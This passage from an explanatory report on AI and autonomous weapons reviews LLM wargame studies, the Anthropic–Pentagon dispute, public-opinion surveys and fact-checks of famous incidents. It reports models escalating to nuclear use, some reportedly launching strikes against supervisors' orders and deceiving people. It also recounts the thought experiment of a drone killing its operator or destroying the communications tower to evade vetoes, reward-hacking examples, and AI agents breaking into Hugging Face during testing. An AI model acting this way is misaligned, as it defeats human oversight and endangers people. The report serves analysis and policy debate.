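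In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for military targets. None of the models' choices, about 650 in total, was a concession. The mildest was to return to the starting position.

| Share of each model's games | Tactical nuclear threshold | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
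| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon. Everything above a certain point on Payne's scale, including threats of a strategic attack, appears to count as crossing the tactical threshold. In one game, Claude justified such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

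Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. The result is still worrying, because a model that looked restrained in peacetime testing might behave very differently when told that it would soon lose.

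The experiment came closest to the theory of accidental escalation with a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's escalations to all-out nuclear war. In one of them, the model had chosen several tactical strikes on military targets. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

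At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, far more often than anyone would expect in real nuclear forces. The experiment can therefore show how models respond to accidents, but not how likely an accident is to start a war. After a nuclear-level action, whether accidental or deliberate, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### How the set-up shapes the results

Researchers write the instructions that set a model's role and goals, and these instructions can push it towards conflict. In some scenarios, Payne told the models that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that instruction to explain why it had to press its advantage. Every game also ended with a winner, so a model could not settle for a draw to avoid a nuclear exchange.

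Instructions that include avoiding escalation can also make models more aggressive. In *Human vs. Machine*, the president told the players to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of priority. With these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire. Both models may have put most weight on the first priority, but the experiment could not establish that.

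The list of actions also matters, because a model can only choose from that list. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and checked their choices against the laws of war. All three attacked civilian targets, with Llama averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. His measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones.

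The models could attack civilian targets only because the list included them. A military planner could remove hospitals and water plants from the list before giving it to the model, which would prevent the most obvious violations. This would not help with a bridge that both soldiers and civilians use, or with a building that someone had labelled wrongly. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions of these models would behave. His finding that the models differed so much is more useful, because an army that picks one over another is also choosing how much risk to civilians it will accept.

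Long games also make extreme results more common. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, 96% of games would cross it at least once (1 − 0.9³¹). The choices were not independent, but the example shows that a very high share of games can turn nuclear even if the models do not choose nuclear weapons every turn.

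Players in these games face no real consequences, such as losing a city or an election. The same is true of human wargames, but human players bring their own fear of nuclear war. Payne suggests that models may lack this fear, or may have learned from Cold War strategists who wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as if they were usable. He also raises the possibility that people only seem as reluctant to use nuclear weapons as they do because no crisis since 1945 has put enough pressure on them. His experiment cannot settle this, because no human teams played the same game.

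### Simple changes and stubborn failures

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They ran the quiet version of Rivera's game ten times for each change, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

One change was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model scores each possible next word, divides the scores by the temperature and turns them into probabilities with softmax, the formula that image recognisers use for their confidence values. Suppose a sentence could continue with "negotiate" or "attack", and "attack" scores five points lower. The model picks "attack" about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 0.005% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely choices rarer, which helps if violence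 is one of them. If "attack" had the higher score, a lower temperature would make the model choose it even more often.

The researchers also changed the instructions. The model already had to write down its private thoughts before acting, and in one version they told it to think about ways to de-escalate.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
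| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They point out that officials already use these models and will continue to, so practical advice is more useful than warnings. They also chose a model they expected to be hard to control, which makes the improvement more impressive.

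Nations in every version still became more aggressive over the 14 days. The version that told the model to think about de-escalation produced no nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten baseline games. With only ten games, the true chance of at least one nuclear attack per game could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The study also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, which matters because a government would not want an adviser that avoided war by giving up every time. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents took advantage of it.

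The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than those Rivera tested. These included o1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering. In simulated settings, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

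These results are compatible with Elbaum and Panter's, because a short instruction can halve a model's average aggression and still fail in the rare case that matters most. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much calmer, a few careless words from a frightened officer might make it more dangerous. Real crises also have deadlines, as Payne's games did. A useful next experiment would repeat those games with Elbaum and Panter's instruction to see whether it still works.

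The evidence so far supports using language models to suggest possibilities that planners have missed, provided that people check the suggestions, but not letting a model decide when weapons may fire. Better average behaviour alone would not justify giving a model that decision, because the model would also have to behave well under pressure and after accidents.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also concerns whether a language model should control weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, explains that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording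 into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report in The Daily Record. The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Justice Department also raised a concern about reliability, telling the court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it may use Claude and might disable systems during an operation.

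The courts have reached opposite results because Hegseth used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, but the appeals court's majority found that the law in its case does not. The majority pointed to an occasion when Claude would not answer questions from one agency's researchers, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

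The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

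On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

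That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". He said that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court's opinion describes two narrower prohibitions, which would allow much military work that does not involve a weapon choosing its own targets.

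## Films, campaign language and public opinion

Many commentators suspect that voters' opinions on whether machines should decide to kill come from films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet has turned against humanity and sends a robot assassin back in time. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes *Army of None*, in which Scharre wonders whether people would fear autonomous lethal machines if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots". Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accuse it of exploiting that fear through its name.

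The complaint about films and campaign language combines three claims: that the phrase "killer robots" makes people more hostile to autonomous weapons, that films do the same, and that people therefore worry about a robot uprising instead of a misread radar track. Survey experiments have tested the effect of the phrase and, less directly, of films. Evidence on the third claim comes mostly from the reasons people give for their opinions.

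### The label and the reminder

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans, asking a random half about "killer robots" and the other half about "autonomous weapons". About 55% of the sample opposed such weapons, and the wording made almost no difference.

Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, reported that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, so the opposition did not come only from people who know war from films. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, at 73%. But a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only about five active-duty troops, so that figure probably comes from very few people.

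Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked 1,000 Americans which hit films and television series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered just before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied what they called the weapons. Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on opinion across the whole sample.

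The 2013 and 2018 results may come from the same respondents, so they should not count as two independent tests. With about 500 people in each group and opinion fairly evenly split, the difference between groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The label clearly does not turn a supportive public against the weapons, but it could still shift opinion by three or four points.

A reminder also adds little to people's exposure to science fiction, since most American adults have already heard of the Terminator. Both groups in the experiment had grown up with robot films, and one had just filled in a short questionnaire about them. The experiment therefore cannot show what people would think if the films had never existed, which was Scharre's question.

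Whole stories may influence people more than a reminder does. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce political trust. The experiments were not about weapons, but they are a reason not to conclude from Young and Carpenter's study, which used a reminder, that fiction has no effect.

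### Heavy viewers

Young and Carpenter found greater opposition to autonomous weapons only among the keenest viewers of science fiction, whom they describe as a small part of the population. These viewers were even more opposed if they had just answered questions about films.

The link between watching films and opposing autonomous weapons is weaker causal evidence than the tests of the label and the reminder. The researchers randomly assigned the wording each person saw, so the groups should have been alike in age, politics and attitudes to war. They could not randomly assign the films people had watched over their lives. Someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films that portray them as dangerous. Someone interested in technology may watch more science fiction and also read more about how weapons fail. Either tendency would produce the same link even if no film changed anyone's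 mind.

The reminder's effect on heavy viewers is better evidence, because the reminder was randomly assigned among them too. But if heavy viewers made up a tenth of the sample, each half would contain only about 50 of them, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points. Researchers who check several subgroups are also more likely to find an effect by luck. If they test five independent subgroups at the usual 5% level and there are no real effects, they have a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result.

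Several surveys on other technologies have linked watching science fiction to greater support for artificial intelligence and gene editing, which makes it less likely that science fiction simply frightens people.

### Horowitz and Carpenter on military necessity

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and found that 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and the rest were unsure. Support was higher among respondents who first read that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was "too early" to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

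"Public conscience" has a legal meaning. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war in cases that treaties do not cover. Campaigners argue that broad public opposition brings autonomous weapons under this clause. Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires and whether polls can measure public conscience.

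Carpenter objected that Horowitz had changed people's opinions instead of measuring them. She argued that pollsters can get almost any answer with a leading question, and that his scenarios mentioned the advantages of the weapons but not malfunctions or dead civilians. She also thought he had asked about the wrong thing, since conscience concerns what people find right, not what they would accept for a military advantage. In her own survey, people had explained their views in their own words. Most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles, along with some practical fears.

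Horowitz replied that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion. In a real debate, they would hear politicians make the arguments he had tested. He had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed. He also pointed out that her question didn't separate people who object to autonomous weapons in particular from people who dislike all weapons.

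Carpenter's question measured opinion before respondents had heard any arguments, while Horowitz's experiment tested how they responded to arguments from one side. The experiment shows that opinion can move, but predicting where it would end up would require testing arguments from both sides. Horowitz's results are a good reason not to treat a poll as permanent, but they give little reason to dismiss the opposition that both surveys found before anyone tried to persuade the respondents.

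### Telling people about error rates

A later experiment addressed the worry about brittleness more directly. In June 2022, *Algorithmic Aversion* asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force preparing to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a drone whose pilot chose the target or one whose software did. Some participants also read how often each type had mistaken civilians for insurgents in previous operations.

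Only 7% of people who read nothing about error rates preferred the autonomous drone. The other percentages below are estimates calculated from that figure and the published odds ratios.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Same for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

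A small advantage in accuracy was enough to persuade most participants, and a larger one persuaded few more. But when the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten wanted a pilot, so fear of errors cannot be their only reason. Telling participants that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. The researchers found limited evidence that people who worried more about human dignity were more opposed.

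Carpenter's objection to Horowitz applies here too, because no group read that the autonomous drone was worse. Participants also had no reason to doubt the error rates, which they were told came from previous operations. In practice, the public would more likely hear a figure from a manufacturer or a defence ministry, perhaps based on easy tests. The confidence of the US Air Force's experimental targeting program, for example, far exceeded its accuracy. A government that quoted such a program's confidence as its accuracy might win considerable support for a weapon that was much less accurate than claimed.

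### What people say they fear

In the group that read nothing about error rates, most people who chose the piloted drone gave reasons to do with mistakes. One was concerned that an autonomous drone "will not be able to distinguish between enemies and civilians". This reasonably describes a recognition failure and has little to do with Skynet. However, participants got the idea from the scenario, since they had all just read that the attack might kill civilians misidentified as targets.

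Other surveys show a similar range of concerns without that prompt. Few of Young and Carpenter's respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Respondents in Carpenter's 2013 survey mentioned civilian deaths, robots going haywire and a greater likelihood of war, which are similar to the risks specialists discuss. In a 2020 Ipsos poll cited in *Algorithmic Aversion*, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable.

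The answers do not support the idea that the public mainly fears a robot uprising, although "going haywire" could mean either a software fault or a rebellion. Films may still have influenced these fears, because people often don't know where their fears came from.

There is also little sign that Americans have come away from films believing that autonomous weapons never miss. In a separate survey of 300 people, the same researchers asked how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average estimate was around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

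### Polls and their wording

The campaign paid for the most widely quoted polls. In December 2020 Ipsos asked people online in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62% opposed using them, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) had reported almost the same result two years earlier, and 56% opposition in 2017. The campaign's sponsorship is a reason to check the wording, but it is close to the Pentagon's definition and mentions neither robots running amok nor any military benefit.

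The low support for the autonomous drone in the Nigerian scenario is compatible with the 38% who supported autonomous weapons in Horowitz's survey, because the questions were different. Horowitz's respondents said whether they supported a kind of weapon, while those given the Nigerian scenario had to choose between that weapon and a drone with a pilot. Somebody can accept autonomous weapons and still prefer a pilot when one is available.

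The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked about autonomous weapons alongside other military uses of AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last use had the least support in every country. Support was generally lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and fell as the machine took over more of the decision.

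The survey described the weapon in rather favorable terms, as a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", so respondents did not have to consider whether it might hit the wrong target. It still came last, which suggests that the dislike of machines killing by themselves is fairly robust. But the survey had only one question for each combination of lethality and autonomy, and the questions differed in other ways too. For example, suggesting evacuation routes sounds more benevolent than jamming an enemy's radios, regardless of who makes the decision.

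Jungherr and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of support for military AI in general was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by a readiness to use military force. People who morally objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were less favourable towards the fully autonomous weapon, but their objection had little bearing on their views of the other uses. The researchers suggest that experience with "smart toasters" may shape support more than fears of killer robots do.

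People who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of military AI. The researchers suggest that some may regard it as a dangerous necessity. The result could also come partly from people who tend to choose high numbers on every scale, since they would appear both more worried and more supportive. Either way, fear of AI does not seem to lead directly to opposing its military use, although the complaint about films assumes that it does. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have much more direct experience of military drones.

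### Campaigners

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used science fiction. Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the campaign and observed its events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She cites two 2014 posts by Mary Wareham, a leading campaigner, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Opponents of these weapons have also made their own fiction, such as the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, which defence analysts criticised as unrealistic.

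Carpenter gathered from conversations with campaigners that they had always meant the phrase "killer robots" more to attract journalists than to frighten the public, and that it had worked. News organisations illustrated articles about treaty talks with pictures of Terminators. The survey experiments could not measure the effect of this coverage, because people in both groups had been reading the same news for years. Even if a label changes nobody's opinion, it can bring the subject to far more people's attention, and those people may then pressure a government.

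The label may also make the subject easier for diplomats to dismiss if they associate it with Arnold Schwarzenegger. No one has reliably measured either the extra attention or the loss of seriousness.

### Officials and Iron Man

Defence officials use the same films. Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collects examples from the Pentagon. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of an armed machine. Robert Work, worried about less cautious rivals, asked what to do if competitors "go to Terminators". Campaigners used the film to argue for a ban, but Work's reference to it could just as easily be used to support an arms race.

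Work preferred a more hopeful picture. He told a conference that when he talked about military AI, people thought of Skynet, but he thought "more in terms of Iron Man", the comic-book hero whose software assistant, JARVIS, helps him fly an armoured suit. Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* reports that he wanted machines that make a person more capable while the person stays in control. He also praised Keith Laumer's stories about the Bolos, giant robot tanks that are loyal to their human officers and often more honourable than them.

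Iron Man leaves out most of what makes it difficult to be the human in the loop. The hero built the suit and understands it, which was not true of the Patriot crews and their system in 2003. A loyal Bolo is misleading in another way, because a loyal machine can still mistake a Tornado jet for a missile.

Work did warn officers against believing that the computer is always right. He cited Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, who beats an unwinnable training exercise by changing the program, and told officers to trust their own judgment. That is good advice when a crew's screen shows a missile that isn't there. On the Vincennes, though, frightened sailors were wrong about the airliner's altitude while the computer's reading was correct. Work's example doesn't help a commander tell which of these situations he is in.

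Officials can also present fiction as a reason people doubt AI. John Shanahan, an Air Force general, told Congress that people needed to see AI working before they would believe it was "real and not just science fiction". But a demonstration under favourable conditions could easily lead the same people to overestimate what AI can do.

These examples show how officials talk, but not how films affect what they decide or buy. The closest study of such decisions is *The Wrath of Khong*, a paper on space policy from the US Air Force's Air University. In it, Slaughter found that historical analogies helped people judge what was at stake and predict whether a policy would succeed, while science fiction analogies did not. He still considers fiction useful for exploring imaginary wars. It is unclear whether his finding applies to autonomous weapons, but an officer would probably learn more about their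 risks from the Tornado report than from *The Terminator*.

### What fiction leaves out

Reynolds is mainly concerned that talk of Terminators hides more ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting surveillance data and recommending targets, which already influence who gets killed. He also worries that such talk encourages unrealistic expectations of what technology can do and makes faster development look like the way to safety.

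The accidents described earlier involved a dead transponder, misunderstood launcher settings and unreliable identification equipment, which would not suit a film about a hostile machine. Such a film needs a machine that has a goal and is good at achieving it. Someone who expects real danger to follow the same pattern may look for bad intentions in the software, when the crew's training or the maintenance log would be more informative.

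The word "autonomous" makes this confusion more likely. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that definitions are so loose that people fill the gaps with imagination. They regard weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. A viewer who thinks "autonomous" means completely beyond human control may conclude that autonomous weapons don't exist yet, even though the Harpy is one.

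Researchers have done little to measure the effects these arguments attribute to fiction. No experiment described here tested whether robot films make people overlook classification errors or make officers trust a machine more. The estimates from the 300 Americans count somewhat against the idea that the public overrates these weapons, but members of the public don't approve targets. A version of the aircraft-identification task could test the effect on officers directly. Half of them would first watch a film with a brilliant and loyal machine, and the researchers would count how often each group accepted the AI's wrong answers.

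Fiction sometimes includes mundane technical failures. In *RoboCop* (1987), a company demonstrates an armed security robot in its boardroom. An executive points a pistol at the robot, it orders him to drop the weapon, and he does. The robot fails to detect that he has dropped it, counts down and shoots him while technicians struggle to switch it off.

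## How analysts check alarming and reassuring claims

Some alarming stories about autonomous weapons come from scientists, UN investigators and air force officers. When analysts checked four of the best-known, some held up much better than others.

### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces, fly up to them and fire a small explosive charge into their heads. An executive boasts that a $25 million order can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. Diplomats at the UN weapons talks in Geneva watched the film that month. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had already warned, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous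 Weapons*, of cheap micro-robots that could "anonymously kill thousands".

Paul Scharre replied to the film in December. In the opening of his article, excerpted in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film works as propaganda but judged it a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop such drones. He accepted that terrorists could build crude armed drones, but argued that a treaty would not prevent this.

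In a January 2018 reply, excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell and three colleagues argued that autonomous weapons are potential weapons of mass destruction because a few people could launch almost any number of them. They also pointed out that the small American Switchblade drone was already in mass production. But a Switchblade's operator picks the target by video, so the drone lacked the autonomy their argument depended on.

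Autonomy would remove a real limit on the size of an attack, the need for one operator per drone. When Ukraine attacked parked Russian bombers in June 2025, it used 117 drones and, according to President Zelensky, as many operators. The film's claim that $25 million is enough to kill half a city is harder to defend. That sum would buy 50,000 drones at $500 each, roughly the cost of a simple Ukrainian attack drone. If 40% of them each killed one person, 20,000 people would die. That is half the population of a very small city, but nearly seven times the death toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacker would also have to arm, transport and launch 50,000 drones without attracting attention.

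Later events have undercut Scharre's doubts about mass production more than his other arguments. Russia and Ukraine now build small attack drones by the million, although human pilots fly most of them and armies buy them mainly to attack soldiers and vehicles. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson, which had killed nearly 150 people, were crimes against humanity. The film was right that small drones make it easy to hunt individuals, but the Kherson attacks did not require autonomy, since human pilots flew those drones too.

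Both sides were partly right about defences. Ukrainians hang nets over roads, much as Scharre suggested. The nets stop some drones, but pilots look for gaps and still kill many soldiers. Cities are harder to protect than roads near the front. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who expects slaughterbots to arrive, points out that governments can't put secret military equipment in the back of police cars. He wants governments to fund many small research projects on defences that could quickly go into production.

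Terrorists and rebels have shown more skill than Scharre's fourth objection implied. Two weeks after his article appeared, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in one night. Russia said it had shot down seven and taken control of the other six. But 13 drones are far fewer than thousands, and as of late 2026 there appears to be no publicly confirmed mass killing by face-recognising microdrones.

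In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, one commenter checked the claim that such weapons were already cheap and feasible against the three years since the film. This is a fair challenge to "already feasible", but it can't refute the film's prediction, which had no date.

Scharre is sceptical about some dangers but takes others seriously. He asked on 80,000 Hours how anyone would end a war happening at superhuman speed.

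### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a 548-page report on the Libyan civil war. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the few sentences that later made headlines. They describe a 2020 offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

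About three months later, several news outlets reported that a drone might have hunted people on its own for the first time. One headline read "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here." In a fact-check that Rešlová reprints, The Verge pointed out that the panel never explicitly said unsupervised machines had killed anyone. The panel's use of "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have been using one.

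The Verge also reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. The panel's sentence about casualties begins with "These", right after mentioning Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and goes on to describe how their crews tried to avoid jamming. The casualties were therefore probably the Pantsirs, and perhaps their crews, rather than the retreating fighters. If so, the published passage does not clearly attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2.

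Two specialists disagreed about what the passage implies. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to choose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that a Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that one had. He also noted that howitzers and long-range rockets took part in the same offensive, so it would be hard to tell which weapon caused any particular death. The manufacturer advertises machine learning that works against vehicles and people, but this is only the company's claim about what its product can do.

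The checks confirmed that the weapon is real and advertised as having an autonomous mode, and that a UN panel believed one side in the war had used it. Nobody has publicly established which mode the drones were in, what they hit or whether anyone died. An operator's testimony or the data stored on a drone might show which mode was used.

### The simulated drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The designers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower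 the operator used to send refusals.

News outlets around the world reported the story as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and on 2 June the society added a correction from Hamilton. He said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

The arithmetic behind the story works. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator vetoes four attacks. The drone scores 60 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator first. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 50, so obeying is better. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, which brings the score back to 100.

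But the incentive exists only if a "no" stops the drone and silence counts as permission. If the drone could fire after a refusal, attacking the operator or the tower would not improve its score. If it needed a "yes" for every shot, killing the operator would leave it unable to score at all. The programmers would also have to include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things the drone could destroy. During training, the software would then have to attack them by chance and score higher as a result.

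Software does exploit badly designed scoring. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets for points, without finishing the race. So although Hamilton's story shouldn't be cited as a test result, a weapons designer could use it as a checklist, starting by making sure that losing contact with the operator never gives the weapon more freedom to fire.

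### Three American jets over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official account, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". The phrase suggested a ground-based missile battery, and a Patriot was an obvious possibility because Patriots had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

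By the next day, people familiar with the incident no longer considered ground fire the leading theory and suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot had launched three missiles. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge.

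New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared on 5 March, two days after the Journal's report. It mentioned that report but claimed the consensus was still that a Patriot was responsible. It linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, but conceded that the public might never learn whether software or people were at fault. It was reasonable to question Patriot's software, but the headline presented a suspicion as evidence of AI's danger.

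A video that emerged around 6 March shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, which made the Patriot theory much less likely. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes the video as unconfirmed but probably genuine, and the weapon as likely a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot said he could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He explained that the aircraft's system signals when it has a good shot, but the missile launches only when the pilot pulls the trigger.

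Even when a pilot pulls the trigger, a software error could have occurred earlier in the chain. A wrong label on a ground controller's screen might have led the controller to send the pilot after the wrong aircraft. The former F/A-18 pilot considered a controller's mistake but found even that hard to believe at such close range. Another pilot asked whether the attack had been deliberate.

Investigators do not appear to have published final findings. In September, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause. The available evidence points to a human pilot, and none of it shows that an autonomous weapon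 was involved.

### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

The drone in Hamilton's story was imaginary, but it is now wrong to conclude that such behaviour happens only in fiction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and carry out many steps by itself.

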